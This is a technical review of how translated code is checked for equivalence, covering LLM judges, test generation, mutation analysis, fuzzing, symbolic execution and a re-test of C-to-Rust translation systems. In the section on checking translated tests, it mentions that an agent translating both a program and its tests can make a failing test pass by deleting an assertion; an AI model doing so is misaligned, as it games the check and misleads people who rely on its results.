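An agreement rate can be misleading when most solutions are correct. Suppose two reviewers each read 200 pairs of solutions and flag ten as faulty, with no pair in common. They agree on the 180 pairs that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%, although they didn't agree on a single fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

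$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

Two independent reviews also allow an estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40, so the second reviewer's 30 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 60 faults. Together, the reviewers found 50, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that one reader overlooks is often hard for the other to see too.

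For others to judge how much a review establishes, the researchers would need to report:

- which pairs of solutions the reviewers compared, and what input domain they assumed;
- how many people read each pair, whether they knew both languages, and whether any of them had written the solution;
- whether they worked independently, and whether they could run the programs;
- how often they agreed before discussing their verdicts, including on the faulty pairs alone;
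- every defect they found, with an input that exposes it.

Planting a few known faults among the solutions would also measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Models as reviewers

A language model can read far more pairs than a person can. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on PolyHuman, a dataset unrelated to PolyHumanEval. PolyHuman contains human-written C++, Java and Python solutions from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems. For each problem and language, they picked two solutions that passed all the tests and one that failed. They combined these into 15 types of pair, such as a passing Java solution with a failing Python one.

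Each model judged 500 pairs of each type and could answer only yes or no. The table shows each model's accuracy, averaged over the pair types in each column.

| Model | Equivalent, same language | Equivalent, two languages | Not equivalent, same language | Not equivalent, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 63% | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
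| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69% | 70% | 49% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 61% | 49% | 46% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38% | 33% | 67% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 98% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 99% | 5% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 2% | 1% |

The last three models labelled almost every pair equivalent. On a benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, this gives an accuracy of about 50%, which looks like guessing. GPT-OSS-20B and CodeLlama-13B had the opposite bias and labelled many equivalent pairs "not equivalent". OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was also slightly biased towards "not equivalent".

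Comparing programs in two languages was no harder for o4-mini than comparing programs in one, probably because independently written solutions already look very different within a single language. The model scored 97% on SeqCoBench, an earlier benchmark of short Python programs with small automatic edits, compared with 87% on PolyHuman's Python pairs. Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini was more likely to call two programs equivalent when their code looked alike, even after they accounted for the correct answer, the problem's difficulty, the language and the programs' length.

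Problem difficulty had a much larger effect than language. On same-language pairs from the easiest problems, o4-mini judged 83% of the equivalent pairs and 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs to be equivalent. On the hardest problems, these rates were 54.2% and 33.3%. With equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, its accuracy would fall from about 89% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

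The model's answers also changed between runs on 162 of 900 pairs (18%) when Sun and colleagues asked it about each pair three times under identical settings. A benchmark maker who uses such a model should therefore ask about each pair several times and record every answer.

Even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when most solutions are correct. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 translated solutions, 50 of them wrong. At its average rates for two languages, o4-mini would flag about 45 of the wrong solutions and 165 of the correct ones, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be justified. Still, a person could check those 210 solutions instead of all 1,000 and miss about five wrong ones.

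All nine models are small or old by late 2026, so a current model would probably do better. But PolyHuman's definition of equivalence makes the estimate optimistic.

### Labels that depend on tests

Sun and colleagues label two solutions equivalent if both pass the tests, and not equivalent if one passes and the other fails. Every non-equivalent pair in PolyHuman therefore differs on an input already in the tests, so PolyHuman can't measure how well a model finds differences that the tests miss. Benchmark makers most need to know this, because a wrong reference solution in a published benchmark has often passed its tests, so its fault may be harder to spot.

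PolyHuman's equivalent pairs have the same weakness as the benchmarks in the earlier sections. If a model detects a difference that the tests miss, its answer counts as an error.

This happened several times. Of the 900 pairs that o4-mini judged three times, it disagreed with the label at least twice on 81. Asking it to reason step by step brought nine of these into line with the label, and Sun and colleagues examined the other 72 by hand:

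| Cause of the disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model reasoned wrongly about what the code does | 38 |
| The model lacked knowledge of a language, an algorithm or the definition of equivalence | 17 |
| The problem accepts more than one output | 13 |
| The two programs really do give different results | 4 |

In one of the knowledge failures, a program used a built-in binary search to find a value's position in a sorted array. If the value appears more than once, the search can return any of its positions, but the model assumed it would return a particular one. Many of the reasoning failures came from small details. For example, the model wrongly judged two programs equivalent because it overlooked that one of them never divides out the prime factors it has already found.

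The 17 pairs in the last two rows were wrongly labeled "equivalent", and o4-mini correctly rejected them. When a problem accepts several outputs, two correct solutions may not be equivalent because they can print different valid answers. In total, o4-mini persistently rejected 35 pairs labeled "equivalent", so about half of its apparent false alarms were correct.

The 17 wrong labels make up 1.9% of the 900 pairs. Sun and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because they examined only pairs on which the model persistently disagreed with the label. If a model and the tests both miss a difference, nobody looks at the pair. The wrong labels also complicate a comparison with two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three models disagreed with the label on 24 pairs, and they may have been right on some of them.

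### Small changes to the code

One way to get better labels is to start with two copies of the same program and change one in a known way. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, did this for part of their benchmark, CETBench. They made between one and five changes to each pair, using seven types of edit, each with a harmless version and a version that breaks the program. For example, the harmless version might rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and the breaking version might do the same but start the counter at 1 instead of 0.

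They also ran the tests after each change. They discarded a supposedly harmless change if any test failed, and kept a breaking change only if at least one test failed. The table shows how often each model judged the edited copies correctly.

| Model | Rejected a broken copy | Accepted a harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.2% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.5% | 98% |
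| GPT-4o | 81% | 97% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 90.5% |

The small models seem to have judged by how similar the code looked, since a copy with one broken line looks almost identical to the original. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, caught most of the broken copies but rejected nearly one harmless rewrite in ten. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first didn't always help. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning first, it rejected only 65.5% of the broken copies.

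A reader can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Oza and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to pairs of different programs that solve the same problem. GPT-5.1 rejected 92.6% of these pairs after a breaking change, but it had already rejected 49.6% of them before the change, when they were equivalent. The researchers read models' explanations for such pairs and found that in many correct rejections, the model cited the difference in algorithm and overlooked the planted error. A reviewer's report is therefore more useful if it identifies the faulty line or an input that exposes the error.

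GPT-4o rejected more pairs, whether or not they were equivalent, when the two programs were in different languages, but its accuracy changed less. It accepted about 66% of unmodified equivalent pairs with one Java and one Python program, compared with 73% of Python pairs. When one solution was wrong, it rejected about 76% of the Java-Python pairs, compared with 67% of the Python pairs.

The results may not generalize well. The 4,800 test pairs apparently come from only eight fairly easy problems, and the prompts leave out the problem descriptions, so the models had no information about which inputs were valid. Whether a rewrite is harmless depends on those inputs. For example, one of CETBench's edits turns `a < b` into `not (a >= b)`. The two conditions agree on all ordinary numbers, but if `a` is NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, the first is false and the second is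 true. Competition problems don't use NaN as an input, so labeling the two versions equivalent is right for CETBench but might be wrong for a numerical library.

### Running a test to settle the question

MatchFixAgent combines reading with execution. Given a function and its translation, it works in three stages:

1. A language model compares six aspects of the two functions: control flow, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and intended behavior.
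2. A coding agent reads the resulting reports, then writes and runs tests in both languages to confirm or refute them. If it finds a difference, it also tries to repair the translation.
3. Another model weighs the reports and test results and gives a verdict.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 2,219 translated functions from 24 projects. They compared its verdicts with those of three automated tools and with the unit tests of RustRepoTrans, a benchmark of human-written Rust translations. The agreement figures in the table cover the functions on which both methods gave a verdict. The last column comes from the 145 disputed cases that the two researchers reviewed.

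| Earlier method | Languages | Functions with a verdict: earlier method | Functions with a verdict: MatchFixAgent | Agreement | Disputes in which MatchFixAgent was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxidizer | Go to Rust | 99.5% | 99.5% | 63.7% | 84.1% |
| AlphaTrans | Java to Python | 56.6% | 99.7% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Skel | Python to JavaScript | 87.5% | 99.7% | 79.3% | 53.5% |
| RustRepoTrans | C, Java and Python to Rust | 99.1% | 96.5% | 80.2% | 12.5% |

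MatchFixAgent gave a verdict on 99.2% of the functions, compared with 71.6% for the earlier methods. The earlier methods often gave no verdict because a project's tests never called the function or because the link between the two languages crashed. MatchFixAgent was right in 60.7% of the reviewed cases where they disagreed.

In the sample of agreed verdicts, four out of 110 were wrong. Combining this sample with the disputed cases, and weighting each method by its number of disputes, gives a rough overall error rate of about 13% for MatchFixAgent's verdicts and 20% for the earlier methods' verdicts. Both figures are uncertain because the reviewers took a few cases from each project regardless of its size.

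The poor result on RustRepoTrans partly reflects a stricter standard of equivalence. In one case, a C function checks for a null pointer and then returns a copy of a stored value, while the Rust version returns a read-only reference to it. MatchFixAgent labelled the two functions different. Rust's type system rules out a null value here and prevents the caller from changing the original, so Ibrahimzada and colleagues judged that a developer wouldn't care about the difference.

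In the reviewed disputes over functions from the three automated tools, MatchFixAgent gave 36 wrong verdicts, 34 of which fall into three groups. In 23, the model made a false claim about the code. In seven, it relied on an input that can't occur in normal use. In the other four, its tests missed an input that would have exposed a difference. The false claims are surprising, since the second stage is meant to catch them. They may get through because a model still decides, in the third stage, how much weight to give the test results.

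Reading alone would probably have missed many differences. Of the six reports in the first stage, the one on the functions' inputs and outputs, including side effects and edge cases, flagged only 52% of the functions that MatchFixAgent eventually judged not equivalent. But the reports seem to have helped the agent decide what to test. Without them, MatchFixAgent's accuracy dropped by 39.7%, although the researchers measured this on cases where the full system had agreed with an earlier method, and they counted that agreement as correct.

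Each verdict took about five minutes and cost $1.22 on average. At that price, comparing PolyHumanEval's new solutions with the Python originals would cost about $2,600.

An exposing input that anyone can run is stronger evidence than an opinion because it doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever found it. A model biased towards "not equivalent" will suggest many false differences, but running the programs rules these out. A skeptical benchmark maker can reproduce a real difference in a few seconds and see what needs fixing. In the emoji example, the two edit distances show that the programs aren't equivalent, even though the paper's explanation of Go's `len` is wrong.

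Three conditions have to hold before different outputs count as a defect, and the reviewed disputes include failures of each:

| Condition | How it failed |
|---|---|
| The input is in the input domain | MatchFixAgent built a map that textrank's public functions never produce |
| Both programs receive the same value | Oxidizer changed some Unicode characters when it converted them from Go to Rust |
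| The difference in results matters | MatchFixAgent objected to a read-only reference in place of a copy |

Faulty conversion or communication between languages caused 27 of the earlier methods' 88 wrong verdicts, and an overly strict definition of equivalence caused another 11. Running the programs again won't reveal these mistakes, because the two programs' outputs will differ from each other every time. Someone has to check the converted values and decide which inputs and differences count, preferably before seeing the results.

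## How can the tests be made stronger?

One input that produces different outputs is enough to show that two solutions aren't equivalent, but someone has to find it. The Python function below counts the exam scores of 50 or more in a list. In the Java translation, we deliberately introduce a boundary error by replacing `>=` with `>`.

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    count = 0
    for s in scores:
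        if s >= 50:
            count += 1
    return count
```

```java
static int countPasses(List<Integer> scores) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int s : scores)
        if (s > 50)
            count++;
    return count;
}
```

Suppose the benchmark's two tests check that `[40, 60, 90]` gives 2 and `[]` gives 0. Both programs pass, but they differ on every list that contains a score of exactly 50. For `[50]`, the Python program returns 1 and the Java program returns 0.

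### Measuring code coverage

A coverage tool records which lines of a program run during the tests. Branch coverage is stricter, because it also requires every condition to come out both true and false. A tester looks for lines and outcomes that the tests never reach, then writes inputs that reach them. For the Java function, the tool would report:

| Test input | Lines that run | Outcomes of `s > 50` | Exposes the error? |
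|---|---|---|---|
| `[40]` | All except `count++` | False | No |
| `[60]` | All | True | No |
| `[40, 60, 90]` | All | True and false | No |
| `[50]` | All except `count++` | False | Yes |

The benchmark's tests reach 100% on both coverage measures but miss the error. The input `[50]` exposes the error even though it leaves a line unexecuted. High coverage is therefore weak evidence of equivalence, though low coverage is still a clear warning about the tests.

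Low coverage is common in real projects. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) translates whole software projects along with their tests. The developers' own tests covered 70.8% of the code on average, and only 38.7% in one project. ReCodeAgent wrote extra tests for functions that no test had called, which raised the average to 85.4%. Two people examined 502 of the new tests and judged that 71.1% effectively exercised code the old tests had missed.

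### Generating new inputs

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each problem, it:

1. gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks for more demanding ones;
2. picks an input at random and changes it slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list;
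3. discards the new input if it is invalid, and otherwise adds it to the pool;
4. repeats the last two steps.

Small random changes alone would probably not expose the error in `countPasses`. Starting from `[40, 60, 90]`, it takes ten changes in the right direction to turn 40 or 60 into 50. If every new input joins the pool and all inputs in the pool are equally likely to be picked, a thousand inputs generated from one seed are on average only six or seven changes away from that seed.

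A model given the Python code is likely to generate test inputs with scores around 50. Even if it generates only `[49]`, one change turns that into `[50]`. Calling a model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so EvalPlus gets about 30 inputs per problem from ChatGPT and creates up to 1,000 more by changing them.

### Using the source program as the oracle

Each new input also needs an expected output. Differential testing removes the need to work it out by hand, because it runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. For a translation, the harness runs the Python source on `[50]` and gets 1, then runs the Java version, gets 0 and reports the mismatch. About one in 20 lists of five random scores from 0 to 100 contains a 50, so a few hundred lists would almost certainly expose the error.

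EvalPlus also uses differential testing to check generated code, with the benchmark's reference solution as the oracle. That solution is only one programmer's reading of the description and may be wrong. In translation, the source program defines the task, so a strictly equivalent translation reproduces any bugs in the source.

The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also singles out the source program as a particularly useful oracle. But differential testing depends on a good generator to choose the inputs.

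### Mutation analysis

EvalPlus changes test inputs, whereas mutation analysis changes the program. A tester plants one small bug at a time in a correct program and checks whether any test fails. The mutation score is the share of planted bugs that the tests catch. Here are six for the Python function, with the results on one of the original tests and on a possible new one:

| Planted bug | `[40, 60, 90]` (correct: 2) | `[49, 50]` (correct: 1) |
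|---|---|---|
| `s >= 50` becomes `s < 50` | 1, caught | 1, missed |
| `count += 1` becomes `count -= 1` | −2, caught | −1, caught |
| `count = 0` becomes `count = 1` | 3, caught | 2, caught |
| `s >= 50` becomes `s > 50` | 2, missed | 0, caught |
| `s >= 50` becomes `s >= 51` | 2, missed | 0, caught |
| `s >= 50` becomes `s >= 49` | 2, missed | 2, caught |

The original tests catch three of the six bugs, since `[]` catches no additional ones. The three they miss all involve the boundary, so the tester knows to look there. With `[49, 50]` added, the tests catch all six. The new test also exposes the error in the Java translation.

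*MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system for updating tests, treats an undetected bug on a line the tests run as a sign of weak assertions. That diagnosis would be wrong for `count_passes`, because its tests already compare the whole return value but lack an input that exposes the bug.

Some changes don't alter the program's behavior, so no test can catch them. For example, if scores are whole numbers, `s > 49` means the same as `s >= 50`. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) recommends removing such changes before calculating the mutation score. Deciding which changes to remove is itself an equivalence problem, and the answer depends on which inputs are valid. If fractional scores are allowed, a test with the input `[49.5]` distinguishes the two conditions.

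*ACT* (2025) plants the bugs in the translation instead, and takes its tests from the source program. In our example, changing `s > 50` to `s >= 50` would repair the Java function. Both versions give the same results on the old tests, so the tester adds the input `[50]`. Because the expected output comes from the Python program, the faulty translation fails the new test. If the expected output came from the faulty translation, the repaired version would fail.

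Planted bugs should also resemble the mistakes that translators make. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) measured its own harnesses with planted bugs, which included forcing an integer calculation into 32 bits.

### What 80 times more tests revealed

Liu and colleagues used EvalPlus to build HumanEval+, the first large demonstration of how much HumanEval's tests miss. It has 764.1 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 by their count of the original. (Four of the original problems check more than 100 random inputs. Without those, the average is 7.3.)

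They scored 26 models on both versions. The table shows the number of problems that five of them solved with one attempt at each:

| Model | Original tests | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) |
| StarCoder | 56 (34.1%) | 48 (29.3%) |

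About one in seven of GPT-4's passing solutions failed the larger suite. That model is long out of date, but several multilingual benchmarks still use the original tests.

Liu and colleagues emphasize that two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+. This result is less solid than the fall in scores. When they drew many samples per problem, Phind-CodeLlama already beat ChatGPT on the original tests (71.6% against 69.4%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama still trailed it on HumanEval+ (54.5% against 62.5%). The ranking of closely matched models depended on the sampling as well as the tests.

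They also looked for smaller suites that would work nearly as well, each containing the original tests and a few new ones. The last column is derived from GPT-4's scores.

| Goal in choosing the new tests | Tests per problem | Caught, of the 20 GPT-4 solutions that HumanEval+ rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same branch coverage as HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 4 |
| Same planted bugs caught | 11.4 | 9 |
| Same wrong solutions from other models caught | 13.8 | 16 |
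| All three | 16.1 | 17 |

On average, fewer than two extra tests per problem matched the full suite's branch coverage, but they caught only a fifth of the rejected solutions. Tests chosen by mutation analysis caught more of them for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but no more than the coverage-based tests for StarCoder and slightly fewer for a few small models. Choosing tests that caught other models' wrong solutions worked best, so benchmark makers have good reason to keep failed translations and use them to select tests.

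### Wrong reference solutions

Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared them with the originals on the new inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

One of the faulty solutions, `valid_date`, rejects 31 December 1999. It contains this condition for months with 30 days:

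```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so `day > 30` applies to every month and the function rejects every date on the 31st. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fix it. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.

People can also find such errors by reading the code, though they seem to miss many. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied six models' solutions to HumanEval. They found 19 by hand that passed all the tests but weren't fully correct. One was a GPT-3.5 function that converts a number to another base. It builds the result digit by digit while `x > 0`, so for 0 it returns an empty string instead of `"0"`.

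Liu and colleagues tested the same six models, though perhaps not the same versions. Based on their scores, HumanEval+ rejected about 60 of 419 passing solutions, roughly three times as many as Wang and colleagues found by hand.

### The larger suites in other languages

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) converted the HumanEval+ tests from Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript, with an average of more than 700 tests per problem in each language. They started from HumanEval-X and also had to modify its reference solutions.

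One Java function passes HumanEval-X but fails the larger suite. It should return the distinct elements of a list in ascending order, but it puts them in a `HashSet` and never sorts them. The small positive numbers in the original test happen to come out in order. Given the numbers from −1 to −6, the function returns them in descending order. It also adds 1 to some elements of the caller's list, which a comparison of return values can't detect.

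Saha, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models*, converted a much smaller suite, with about 16 tests per problem, to the same three languages. They had first examined Java tests that Pan and colleagues released in 2023 for an earlier translation study. Some files were unfinished, with comments such as "Continue writing tests here following the format above". Such a file still compiles and runs, so a wrong translation can pass because most of the tests are missing. Saha and colleagues completed the tests and ran them all against the reference solutions.

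Benchmarks that cover more languages generally still use the weaker tests. For HumanEval-X++, Yuki and colleagues converted the original HumanEval tests. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as Python benchmarks. MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as MBPP.

A test suite for Java or Rust needs inputs aimed at the differences between that language and Python, as well as converted Python tests. EvalPlus chose its inputs based on Python solutions, so they won't necessarily include the largest 32-bit integer or an emoji.

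### Tests written from the source program

Rabbi, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *BabelCoder*, describe a translation system that writes its own tests. Its test agent, a component that uses GPT-4o, takes these steps:

1. It gives the model the source program and asks for ten inputs that are complex, difficult or corner cases.
2. It runs the source program on them and records the outputs.
3. It runs the translation on the same inputs.
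4. It reports any failures to another component, which repairs the translation.

After each repair, the agent generates ten new test inputs. The model has no access to the translation when it generates them, so a mistake in the translation can't influence the tests. However, the same model writes the translation, so it may miss the same cases in both the translation and the tests.

The system stops repairing a translation once it passes the generated tests, so those tests no longer give independent evidence that it is correct. For that, Rabbi and colleagues use the benchmarks' own tests as held-out inputs. The table gives the average accuracy on each kind of test:

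| Benchmark | Held-out tests per program | Accuracy on generated tests | Accuracy on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar, 8 language pairs | About 20 | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| EvalPlus, Python to Java | About 16 | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| CodeNet, 20 language pairs | 1 | 91.4% | 96.0% |

Accuracy is consistently higher on the benchmark's tests only for CodeNet, where one test per program is easy to pass, although the paper says this of all the benchmarks. On the other two, accuracy falls when the translations are run on tests that weren't used in the repairs. The largest drop is for Python-to-C++ translation on Avatar, from 94.2% to 87.9%.

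The generated tests may still help the system produce correct translations. On EvalPlus, a version that repaired only compilation errors solved 131 of 164 problems, and one that also used generated tests solved 134. The second version solved nine problems that the first had failed, but failed six that the first had solved. Because the model's output varies between runs, the net gain of three could be due to chance.

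BabelCoder has no held-out tests for the TransCoder set. Its 92.2% score there, slightly above a rival system's 89.5%, therefore comes only from the kind of test that guided its repairs.

### Checking translated tests

Translating existing tests into the target language can weaken them. If one agent translates both the program and its tests, it can make a failing test pass by deleting an assertion. ReCodeAgent has a separate agent run the tests and report failures. To see whether anything had been lost, Ibrahimzada and colleagues compared 1,484 translated tests with the originals:

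| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same number of assertions | 1,473 of 1,484 tests |
| Same expected value in equality assertions | 1,891 of 1,891 assertions |
| Correct according to human reviewers | 88% of a sample |

The 11 tests with a different number of assertions all came from Java projects, and the original tests were unusually long, some with more than 50 assertions. A program can run the first two checks on every test, which makes them useful for any benchmark. But the reviewers found problems in about one test in eight, so a test can keep its assertions and expected values and still be wrong in some other way.

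A test's inputs can change between language versions. In a test suite that an earlier project had published as validated, a Java test passes two strings to a function, while its Python version passes a list. Counting assertions wouldn't reveal this, so a benchmark maker should also compare the arguments of each call.

A faithful copy of a test also keeps the original's weaknesses. One Go test only checks that a name-parsing function doesn't crash on "I am a Popsicle". A Rust translation of the function passed that test but returned the wrong full name. Comparing its output with the Go function's output exposed the mistake.

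### Wrong sources and invalid inputs

The faulty Python `valid_date` rejects 31 December. If it is used as the oracle, an equivalent Java translation also rejects that date and rightly passes. But a correct Java program written from the description would fail against the same recorded outputs, so the source program itself needs to be checked against the description.

Saha and colleagues found a related problem in Avatar, where some recorded outputs didn't match those of the source program. If a recorded output was cut short, they replaced it with the full output. They excluded 21 programs for which no recorded output matched, since they couldn't construct valid tests for them.

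The harness also has to compare the right result. Of the 464 TransCoder functions that Rabbi and colleagues used, 33 return nothing and instead print their answer or change their arguments. A harness that compares only return values could pass almost any translation of these functions. Rabbi and colleagues added return statements to them by hand.

Finally, a source program may return an answer for an input that makes no sense. `count_passes([3000000000])` returns 1 in Python, but the Java function can't accept a number that large. Rejecting the translation for this would be a false failure if exam scores run from 0 to 100. To prevent such cases, Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions for 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems and discarded any generated input that broke them. For `count_passes`, the precondition could be:

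```python
assert all(0 <= s <= 100 for s in scores)
```

The generator should apply this check before it converts an input into each language, so that every language gets the same set of valid tests.

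## What do fuzzing and formal proof establish, and how did they fare when re-tested?

Researchers who build systems to translate C into Rust, a language that rules out many of C's memory errors, often check the translations with more than a fixed set of tests. Some use fuzzing, which runs both programs on generated inputs, and others try to prove that no input makes the two programs behave differently. In November 2026, Muhammad Hassnain re-tested the published translations of eleven such systems for *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*. Some translations from each system were faulty, and about two-thirds of the faulty ones had passed the system's own check.

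### Fuzzing across languages

A fuzzer generates inputs automatically and runs a program on them to look for failures. Fuzzing a translation is differential testing with such a generator, and much of the work lies in moving values between the two languages. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, built a fuzzer for Fluorine, their system for translating C and Go into Rust. It:

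1. generates an input for the source program;
2. converts the input into Rust values, for example a Go slice into a Rust vector;
3. runs both programs;
4. matches up the results, including changes to the arguments and global variables;
5. repeats until it finds a difference or runs out of time.

Eniser and colleagues consider a translation "validated" if none of the inputs generated within the time limit exposes a difference. Other inputs might still expose one.

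Take a C function that computes a delivery charge, and a Rust translation with a mistake at the boundary:

```c
int charge(int grams) {
    if (grams > 2000) return 900;
    return 400;
}
```

```rust
fn charge(grams: i32) -> i32 {
    if grams >= 2000 { return 900; }
    400
}
```

The functions differ only on the input 2000, which a random sample of 32-bit integers will almost never include. Fuzzers often favor boundary values such as 0 and the largest integer, but 2000 is a boundary only in this function.

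### Finding an exposing input with a solver

Symbolic execution runs a program on a symbol that stands for any value, here $g$ for the weight in grams. At each `if`, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. Each function has two paths, so there are four pairs of paths. For each pair, a solver looks for a value of $g$ that satisfies both conditions and makes the outputs differ.

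| C path | Rust path | Values of $g$ that take both paths | Exposing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g > 2000$, returns 900 | $g \ge 2000$, returns 900 | All above 2000 | None, same output |
| $g > 2000$, returns 900 | $g < 2000$, returns 400 | None | None |
| $g \le 2000$, returns 400 | $g \ge 2000$, returns 900 | Only 2000 | 2000 |
| $g \le 2000$, returns 400 | $g < 2000$, returns 400 | All below 2000 | None, same output |

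The solver finds 2000 almost at once, and anyone can run both programs on that input to confirm the difference. If we change `>=` to `>` in the Rust function, none of the four combinations has a solution. The paths cover every 32-bit integer, so this proves that the functions are equivalent. A fuzzer would have to try all 4.3 billion inputs to establish the same thing.

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compares the results of symbolic execution without a solver. It turns the symbolic results of a function and its translation into graphs, then counts the edits needed to make the graphs match. Zero edits means that the formulas have the same form. A higher count doesn't prove that the functions differ, because $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$ have different graphs but always have the same value.

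The main example is a C function that decodes one UTF-8 character. For invalid text, it should return −1 and store the first byte in an output variable. Given the bytes `C2 41` (in hexadecimal), the C function stores `C2`, but the Rust translation stores `02` because it lacks the line that restores the first byte. The library's unit tests miss this because they check only that the function returns −1.

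A fuzzer that compares the stored byte as well as the return value would probably expose the mistake within a few dozen random pairs of bytes, because about one pair in eleven consists of a valid first byte of a two-byte character and an invalid second byte. Bai and Palit argue that fuzzers would struggle here because they have no built-in knowledge of UTF-8, which seems too pessimistic given that rate.

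### What a bound leaves out

Loops make proof harder because a loop that can run any number of times creates a separate path for each possible number of iterations. A bounded model checker checks only runs with at most $k$ iterations. A translation that Hassnain found to be wrong shows the effect of this limit. The C function computes the $n$th hexagonal number, $n(2n-1)$, but the Rust version adds up the first $n$ odd numbers in a loop, which gives $n^2$.

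| $n$ | C result | Rust result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |

For non-negative $n$, a model checker with a bound of one iteration would find no difference, but with a bound of two it would find the difference at $n = 2$. Finding a mistake that first matters on the tenth iteration requires a bound of at least ten.

This translation came from VERT, a system that Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, designed to produce Rust with formal guarantees. VERT compiles the source program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can target, and converts the result to Rust by fixed rules. The output is almost unreadable, but it serves as the oracle for a readable translation written by a language model. Each readable translation then goes through up to three stages, with a limit of 120 seconds for each:

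| Stage | What passing means |
|---|---|
| Random testing | No generated input exposed a difference |
| Bounded verification | No difference exists in runs with at most $k$ loop iterations |
| Full verification | The same, and no run can exceed $k$ iterations |

With Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, 54% of the translations passed random testing and 42% passed bounded verification. Only 43 of about 1,400 programs passed full verification. One reason full verification is difficult is that some inputs will exceed any practical bound, as in the hexagonal-number function, where $n$ can be any 32-bit integer.

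Even full verification covers only the inputs the harness can generate. VERT's harness generates lists only up to the length used in a sample call, so verification misses differences that appear only with longer lists.

### A proof that checks nothing

A model checker needs a harness that states what to prove. Usually it ends with an assertion that the two outputs are equal, and the model checker reports success if no run can violate the assertion. But if no run can reach the assertion, no run can violate it either. Consider this harness in pseudocode:

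```
n = any integer
assume n > 0 and n < 0
assert original(n) == translation(n)
```

No integer satisfies the assumption, so the proof is vacuous and succeeds for any two functions, even if one returns `n` and the other returns `n + 1`. A larger bound doesn't help. A simple way to detect the problem is to give the harness a translation known to be wrong and see whether the proof still succeeds.

### The re-test of eleven systems

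Hassnain first surveyed 34 C-to-Rust systems that use a language model and report a success rate from an automatic check. Only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. In 25 of the systems, the model repairs its translations after running them on inputs, and only six of those report results on held-out inputs.

For eleven systems, both the original C and the system's Rust translation had been released in a form that runs as ordinary software. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs and compared every observable output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. Almost all the inputs came from fixed scripts. Integer arguments, for example, included the ends of their range and values next to powers of two.

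The re-test found 160 separate defects in 126 translations. The table's last column shows mutation analysis results for Hassnain's own harnesses, where the paper reports them.

| System | Translations tested | Defective | Accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs caught in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (integers), 60% (arrays) |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
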